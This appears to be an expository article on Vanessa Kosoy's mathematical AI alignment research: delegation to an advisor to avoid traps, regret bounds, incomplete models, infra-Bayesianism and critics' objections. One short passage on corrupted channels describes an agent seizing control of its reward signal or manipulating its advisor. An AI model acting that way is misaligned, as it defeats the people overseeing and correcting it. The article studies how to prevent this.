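The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and one of those hypotheses is true, the action is safe. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action in that state, because observations in other states may already have ruled out the hypotheses under which the advisor would never take it.

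Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a far-fetched hypothesis whose probability never reached zero could force the agent to keep asking the advisor. However, the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most η(N − 1).

The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so observing the advisor's choice reduces its uncertainty by at least order ηε. The initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε).

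A high threshold risks discarding the truth, and a low one means more delegation. Similarly, short intervals interrupt long-term plans, while long ones keep the agent on a mistaken hypothesis. Kosoy balances these costs by making η shrink as t^(−1/4) and L grow as t^(1/4). The agent then loses at most a share

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (M + 1)/t]^(1/4)

of the total reward, where A is the number of actions and C is a constant. M is closely related to the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state goes on mattering under the optimal policy. Roughly, M gives the number of rounds' worth of reward that a mistake can cost when it isn't fatal.

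By this formula, doubling M + 1 requires a horizon twice as long for the same guarantee, and halving ε requires one at most twice as long, but doubling the number of hypotheses requires one more than 64 times as long. With ten hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1 and M = 9, the expression in brackets falls below 1 only when t exceeds about 300 million, so even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee nothing for shorter horizons.

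Apart from such factors, the number of delegations grows only as t^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million rounds. The 2017 inverse scheme needed about 10,000 because its agent also had to learn the reward from the advisor. The agent still has to know t in advance to set η and L, so the guarantee does not cover an agent that runs for an unknown length of time.

### Which environments the theorem covers

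Michael Cohen commented under the October 2017 post that he had searched it for the word "ergodic" and not found it. In an ergodic environment, the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps. The proof assumes that every state is reachable from the starting state and discards any that are not. Cohen thought this might leave only one state, and concluded that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which case it would be useless for learning to avoid traps.

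Nobody answered him there, but he confused being able to reach a state from the start with being able to return from it. In Kosoy's example of actions a and b, the agent can reach the trap from the start by taking b, and no action leads out. The assumption therefore does not exclude the trap, and the environment is not ergodic. The proof discards only states that no sequence of actions can reach, which cannot affect the agent's reward.

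The restriction to finite Markov decision processes matters more. In November 2017 Kosoy gave an example outside that class where delegation fails. It has two possible environments. In both, the agent can take actions a and b any number of times before taking action c. If it takes c after m rounds, it receives rewards over roughly the next m rounds and none afterwards. The frequency of those rewards equals the share of a's among the earlier actions in one environment and the share of b's in the other.

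Each wrong choice between a and b loses only about one round's reward, so a sane advisor may choose between them with equal probability. The agent cannot tell the two environments or their advisors apart until it takes c, and by then it is too late to change anything. Although no single choice is a trap, the wrong choices together lose as much reward as one, and no agent can earn more than half of the attainable reward on average over the two environments.

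### Corrupted channels and catastrophes

An agent that learns from rewards and advice can go wrong if something tampers with either, for instance if the agent seizes control of its own reward signal or manipulates the advisor. Kosoy calls the resulting states corrupt. The October 2017 post assumes that a sane advisor, starting from an uncorrupted state, never takes an action that could lead to a corrupt one, and that the agent can avoid corrupt states without losing much reward. The proof treats corruption as a trap that gives zero reward, whatever the compromised signal reports, and the regret bound keeps the same form. According to MIRI, the protection from traps also covers harmful self-modifications. The 2019 paper omits the corruption result for lack of space.

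These assumptions still require an advisor who can avoid every catastrophe. Kosoy wanted to model an AI that prevents disasters its operators cannot prevent, such as the creation of a hostile AI. If a disaster might happen in any round, every delay reduces long-run reward, so a sane advisor would already have to follow the best plan to prevent it.

In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), she therefore divides the uncorrupted states into dangerous ones, where a catastrophe threatens, and safe ones, where the agent has averted it. The advisor has to be fully sane only in safe states. In dangerous states, it may lose long-run reward at a small rate δ per round. If the optimal policy takes τ rounds on average to reach safety, the agent's regret is at most of order

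max(δt, 1) · (τ/t)^(1/4) + τδ

For this to be small, δ must be well below t^(−3/4). With a horizon of a million rounds, the catastrophe rate must be well under one in 32,000 per round. If the rate is also above one in a million, a catastrophe is likely within the horizon unless somebody acts.

Kosoy's example resembles a combination lock. To be safe, the agent must enter the right string of n binary digits, and entering a wrong one is fatal. The agent can add a digit or delete the last one, and each step carries a risk δ of catastrophe. The advisor recognises the right string, but otherwise adds and deletes digits at random. With n = 30 and δ = 1/n⁵, or about one in 24 million, going straight to the right string carries a risk of about one in 800,000. The advisor alone would need something like 2³⁰ rounds, about a billion, to find the string, and a catastrophe would almost certainly happen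 first.

The agent succeeds with probability approaching 1 as n grows, because it can take the advisor to a candidate string and see whether the advisor would enter it. Kosoy compares this to Paul Christiano's proposal for approval-directed agents, where the string corresponds to a plan that the advisor may approve. But the bound on the agent's risk shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound is 43% at n = 30 and doesn't reach 10% until n = 10,000. The agent also begins with a fixed list of N candidate strings, while the advisor searches all 2ⁿ, so some of the agent's advantage comes from what Kosoy put into its prior.

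### Later results on asking for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) drop the list of hypotheses in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, their agent receives an input and either acts or queries a mentor, whose fixed policy need not be optimal. The payoff of an action is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

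Multiplying the payoffs gives the agent's overall chance of survival, and regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. Keeping this regret small is a stricter standard than keeping the average loss per round small. With a 0.1% risk in each of 1,000 rounds, the average loss is small, but the chance of surviving every round is only 37%.

Instead of using a prior, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input, with a difference in payoff of at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. They first prove that this assumption is not enough in general. In the worst case, any algorithm that queries at a rate tending to zero is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor can avoid one with certainty. Kosoy proved no comparable limit on how rarely an agent can ask. Her upper bounds are consistent with this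 result because her agent has only finitely many hypotheses to distinguish.

They then give an algorithm whose regret and query rate both tend to zero if the mentor's policy comes from a known, sufficiently simple class. One sufficient condition is finite Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of whether a learner can succeed when an adversary picks the inputs. Even the class of rules that compare a number between 0 and 1 with a threshold fails this condition. The algorithm still works for such classes if their VC dimension, a weaker measure of complexity, is finite and the adversary cannot concentrate the inputs too heavily in any small region.

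The result by Plaut and colleagues covers infinitely many possible policies and continuous inputs, where the agent may never see the same situation twice. Kosoy's 2019 theorem covers neither. But Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor on the same sequence of inputs, while Kosoy compares the agent with the optimal policy for the whole environment, accounting for how actions affect later states. Her theorem can therefore guarantee that an agent does far better than an advisor who is merely sane.

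## Incomplete models, the learning-theoretic agenda and infra-Bayesianism, 2017–2026

Kosoy's delegation theorems assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly, which learning theorists call the realizable case. This assumption is hard to justify for an agent that is part of the world it is learning about. The agent has to compute what each hypothesis predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation to run than the agent itself. The world contains the agent, and perhaps other agents at least as powerful, so none of those hypotheses can describe it in full. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation finishes.

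### Learning one fact about a sequence

Suppose every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no describable rule. A good forecaster should learn to predict the even-numbered bits, even though it will never learn to predict the others.

A Bayesian forecaster can fail at this. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses. On the first, every even-numbered bit is 0 and each odd-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.1. On the second, every bit is a fair coin toss. If 90% of the odd-numbered bits turn out to be 1s, the first hypothesis gives each pair of bits a probability of about 0.125 on average, and the second gives it 0.25. The odds in favour of the second hypothesis therefore double with every pair. After twenty pairs they are about a million to one, so the forecaster gives the next even-numbered bit about a 50% chance of being 0, even though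 all twenty so far have been 0.

A richer list of hypotheses would help. Kosoy's 2023 status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a version of Solomonoff induction learns to predict a computable part of an uncomputable sequence. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and she listed extending the result to parts that are partly random as an open problem.

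In 2017 Kosoy took a different approach, using incomplete models, first in forum posts and then in a paper. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, where "convex" means that every mixture of two members is also a member. For example, one such set contains all distributions that give probability 1 to every even place being 0. This model puts no condition on the odd places, so no outcome there can count against it.

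Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, each a set of probability distributions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that holds for the true source. Several models may hold at once. The source can be any distribution in the set, and an adversary who sees the forecasts may even choose it as the sequence goes along.

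The models can also be statistical. Suppose each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and a model requires only that each value always has a probability of at least 0.1. Any process fits this model if it is observed through a faulty sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

Kosoy's forecaster is reliable only over a stretch of the future that the designer fixes beforehand, whereas a Bayesian forecaster that has learned a true hypothesis is reliable arbitrarily far ahead. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy left computing time out of the analysis.

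### Forecasts as market prices

The construction comes from the market in logical induction, with its traders renamed gamblers. A ticket that pays 1 if the next bit is 0 costs the probability the forecaster gives to a 0. Each incomplete model has gamblers whose bets make money if the model holds. The forecaster sets prices so that the gamblers as a group cannot make a net profit, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. Each gambler's profit is therefore bounded.

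In the bit sequence, one gambler buys a ticket on 0 before every even place. The gambler never loses, and gains 0.2 when the price is 0.8. If the gambler's total profit cannot exceed 10, say, the price can be below 0.9 at most 100 times, so it has to approach 1.

For other models, the bet is less obvious, but convexity guarantees that one exists. When a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, a flat surface separates the two, and that surface defines a bet with a positive expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Without convexity, the forecast could be a mixture of distributions in the set without itself being in the set, and then no single bet would work against it.

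Unlike logical induction, Kosoy's market prices events in a random sequence, and each forecast is a full distribution over everything still to come.

### The 2018 agenda

In July 2018 Kosoy placed this work in a larger programme, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*. She proposed to specify the properties an agent should provably have before looking for algorithms. Her framework was learning theory, which already studies how much data and computing time a task needs. The long-term aim was a quantitative theory of risk. The main alignment problems in the essay are how an AI can learn its users' values, how to prevent goal-seeking processes with their own aims from arising inside a learner, and how a system could improve itself safely. Kosoy relied mainly on delegation to address traps and corrupted rewards, and used incomplete models to handle worlds too complex for any full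 hypothesis.

Kosoy repeated the case for theory in the 2023 report. Once a design has been proved safe, the remaining doubt is about the proof's assumptions. Similarly, in cryptography, a provably secure protocol doesn't protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Experiments alone cannot show how results will carry over to larger systems or new algorithms. A theory also improves informal reasoning, just as concepts such as heat and entropy help an engineer who isn't calculating anything.

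The report starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable model of an ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff's prior with the maximisation of expected reward. Some of AIXI's problems, such as limited computing power, traps and the lack of a realizable hypothesis, are familiar from the early posts. Others concern the agent's values and point of view. AIXI's rewards depend only on what it observes, while people also care about things they never see. AIXI also prefers hypotheses that give a simple account of its own observations, whereas a physicist prefers simple laws for particles and fields. Those laws would look very complicated if restated as colour values on someone's retina.

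Even in a world without traps, learning can take exponentially many attempts. Suppose an agent earns nothing until it enters a password of n binary digits, and a wrong attempt only sends it back to the start. The password takes about n bits to describe, and the agent is never more than about n steps from success, but finding the password takes roughly 2ⁿ attempts. So no general regret bound can grow only moderately with the complexity of the environment and the distance between its states.

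### From forecasting to choosing

A forecaster can make no prediction about the odd-numbered bits, but an agent has to act even when its hypothesis doesn't determine the consequences. In August 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed a way to do this in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. The agent calculates each policy's expected utility under every distribution that the hypothesis allows, then chooses the policy whose lowest expected utility is highest. Appel and Kosoy use the name Murphy for the imaginary opponent who picks the worst case.

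Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and a correct bet pays 1. Betting on heads guarantees an expected 0.3, and betting on tails guarantees 0.4. An agent that tosses a separate fair coin to decide its bet wins with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = 0.5

whatever p is. No other mixture does as well. An agent that favours heads wins less than half the time if p is 0.3, and one that favours tails wins less than half the time if p is 0.6.

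A Bayesian who spreads belief evenly over the interval would put the chance of heads at 0.45 and bet on tails, expecting 0.55. That is more than 0.5 if the even spread is right, but if p is 0.6, the Bayesian gets 0.4.

The guarantee of 0.5 holds only if whatever determines p cannot see the result of the agent's own toss. If Murphy could see it, he would set p to 0.3 against a bet on heads and 0.6 against a bet on tails, and the mixed strategy would average 0.35. Betting on tails outright would then be best. Partly for this reason, the 2020 posts consider only deterministic policies and treat a random number generator as part of the environment, where it may be biased or readable by an opponent.

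### Why updating needs extra numbers

Appel had planned only a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the plan failed because they could find no good way to update a set of environments on new evidence. Appel and Kosoy illustrate the difficulty with two environments in which the agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In COPY, the agent gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

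When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps in COPY and doesn't lower the reward in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent only has to plan what to say after heads. Its expected rewards before the toss are as follows.

| Planned response to heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin then lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so the agent keeps both. Either answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so both answers have a worst case of 0 and the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan.

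The missing information is what the agent would have earned had the coin landed tails, which contributes 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. A Bayesian can forget such amounts, because adding a constant to the payoff in one environment raises the average for every action equally. When an agent maximizes its minimum payoff across environments, the constant matters because it can change which environment is worst. Appel and Kosoy therefore attach a constant to each distribution and keep the distribution scaled by the probability it gave to what the agent saw. The resulting sets of pairs, which they call infradistributions, let an agent update and still act as it would have planned to beforehand.

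### Environments that predict the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. An open box always holds $1,000. Agents who take only the closed box end up richer, but an ordinary reinforcement learning environment can respond only to the agent's actions, not to its policy.

Appel and Kosoy avoid this problem by listing one environment for each possible prediction and adding a rule that an agent who defies the prediction goes to "Nirvana", a state of infinite reward. Murphy, the adversary who picks the worst environment for the agent, therefore always picks the one with the correct prediction. The worst case is then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

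A commenter called this a shell game that adds infinite rewards only so that the minimum will ignore them. Kosoy replied that a later version needs no Nirvana because it gives the mismatched outcomes zero probability. She also thought the objection missed the point, which concerns learning. A classical reinforcement learner can fail to reach the best reward in repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian one provably reaches it under a condition called pseudocausality.

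The condition excludes cases where the reward depends on what the agent would do in a situation that is impossible under its hypothesis. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large box only if the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would take both therefore never sees the large box full. Kosoy doubts that a learner should succeed here, since an agent that observes something impossible under a hypothesis ought to drop the hypothesis. The commenter expected a learning agent to succeed in such cases.

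### Regret bounds from 2024 to 2026

A decision rule is of little use unless the agent can learn which hypothesis is true. Kosoy studied this learning problem in a simple setting in her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), written at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem under Shai Shalev-Shwartz. In each round the agent picks an option, or "arm", and an adversary picks a distribution from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The agent then sees the outcome and collects a reward. Regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and the best worst-case total available to someone who knew the true hypothesis but couldn't foresee the adversary's choices.

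For a large class of problems with a linear structure, the regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it is about 1,000 rounds' worth of reward, ignoring constants. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the theory to a general framework that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Neither work shows that an efficient algorithm can achieve the bounds.

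Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, found a special case where one can. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations connecting the arm to the average outcome. The equations might fix the sum of two components, for example, and leave the adversary to decide how to divide it. A simpler algorithm in the same paper shows the idea:

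1. The agent keeps a set of average outcomes that it believes the adversary can produce. The set starts out very small.
2. It picks the arm with the best worst case over that set, and plays it for n rounds.
3. If the average outcome of those rounds lies outside the set, the agent enlarges the set to include it.

The agent thus starts with an optimistic estimate of the harm the adversary can do, and corrects it when the adversary surprises it. It enlarges the set only about log n times, and loses at most n rounds to each surprise. Averaging over n rounds leaves an error of about 1/√n per round, so the total regret is roughly n + T/√n. When T is a million, setting n = 10,000 makes the two terms equal and bounds the regret at about 20,000 rounds. The full algorithm reduces the regret's growth rate to √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and runs in polynomial time.

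Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard. So efficient learning of this kind is possible only in a narrow range of cases, even without traps or any memory from one round to the next.

### Links to the early posts

Kosoy connects infra-Bayesianism to the incomplete models of 2017. The 2020 introduction presents the theory as replacing all her earlier posts on those models and including their ideas as special cases. She lists the forecasting paper and *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* in her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*.

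She returned to logical uncertainty in the 2023 report with a proposal for metacognitive agents, which can run programs of their choice and learn from the outputs. Such an agent would form beliefs about computations the same way it forms beliefs about the outside world. She contrasts this with logical induction, where the theorems arrive in an order the reasoner cannot influence.

Other connections are a reader's inference. One research direction in the 2023 report assumes that the agent already knows some safe actions and can discover more by exploring those. This resembles delegation, with a list of safe actions in place of the advisor. The password game resembles the combination lock in Kosoy's 2017 work on catastrophes, but has no advisor. The 2026 paper's requirement of polynomial running time recalls the estimators, although the proofs use different mathematics.

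### Criticism and current work

Readers most often complain that the theory is too hard to read. adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, called the original posts "really dense", and a sympathetic reader had trouble understanding parts of Kosoy's point of view in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. A mathematician who spent three and a half months on the subject during a fellowship reported in 2023 that, according to Kosoy, only three people in the world fully understood the sequence.

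Kosoy has responded mainly by teaching. She recorded *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* for scholars she mentored in the winter of 2024 through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The 2020 sequence now carries a notice advising newcomers to read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* links to further calls for mentees in February 2025 and January 2026. In a later review of the 2023 report, she wrote that problems ready to work on still outnumbered competent researchers. She now works at the Technion in Haifa and at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. Her recent projects also include what she calls ambiguous online learning, where a learner may offer several labels for an item as long as one is correct and none is predictably wrong.

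An early commenter objected to choosing plans by their worst case. He wrote that his own worst case was having a stroke in the next few seconds, but he doesn't choose plans by how well they would work if that happened. Kosoy answered that the agent has a prior over many hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one. A hypothesis that sets a low upper limit on the probability of a stroke lets the agent plan normally.

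The answer works only if the agent has such a hypothesis and learns to trust it. In the coin example, an agent that knows only the range from 0.3 to 0.6 settles for 0.5 per bet, and by the infra-Bayesian standard it has no regret. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, betting on heads would earn 0.6 per bet. The agent can earn the extra 0.1 only if its list also includes a narrower hypothesis, such as a range from 0.55 to 0.65.

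More broadly, the mathematician on the fellowship thought the theory consisted mostly of definitions and conjectures, with few proven advantages over AIXI. The regret bounds since 2024 partly address that criticism. He also doubted that the first dangerous AI systems would be close enough to any ideal agent for such theorems to matter. For comparison, Napoleon had goals and changed his mind when the evidence changed, but a better theory of rational choice would hardly have helped the British generals predict him or his schoolteacher make him a peaceful citizen.

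In her shortform, Kosoy writes that before trusting an AI she would want a detailed mathematical theory, with assumptions checked against computational experiments and other sciences. She also considers it plausible that deep learning already approximates the kind of prior she is looking for. But she gives the theory of deep learning a low priority, because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough might make AI more capable before anyone knows how to align it.

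The critic's question remains open, because the regret bounds apply to algorithms with an explicit list of hypotheses, and nobody has shown that a trained neural network behaves like such an algorithm. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic the agenda would lead to a solution, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time.
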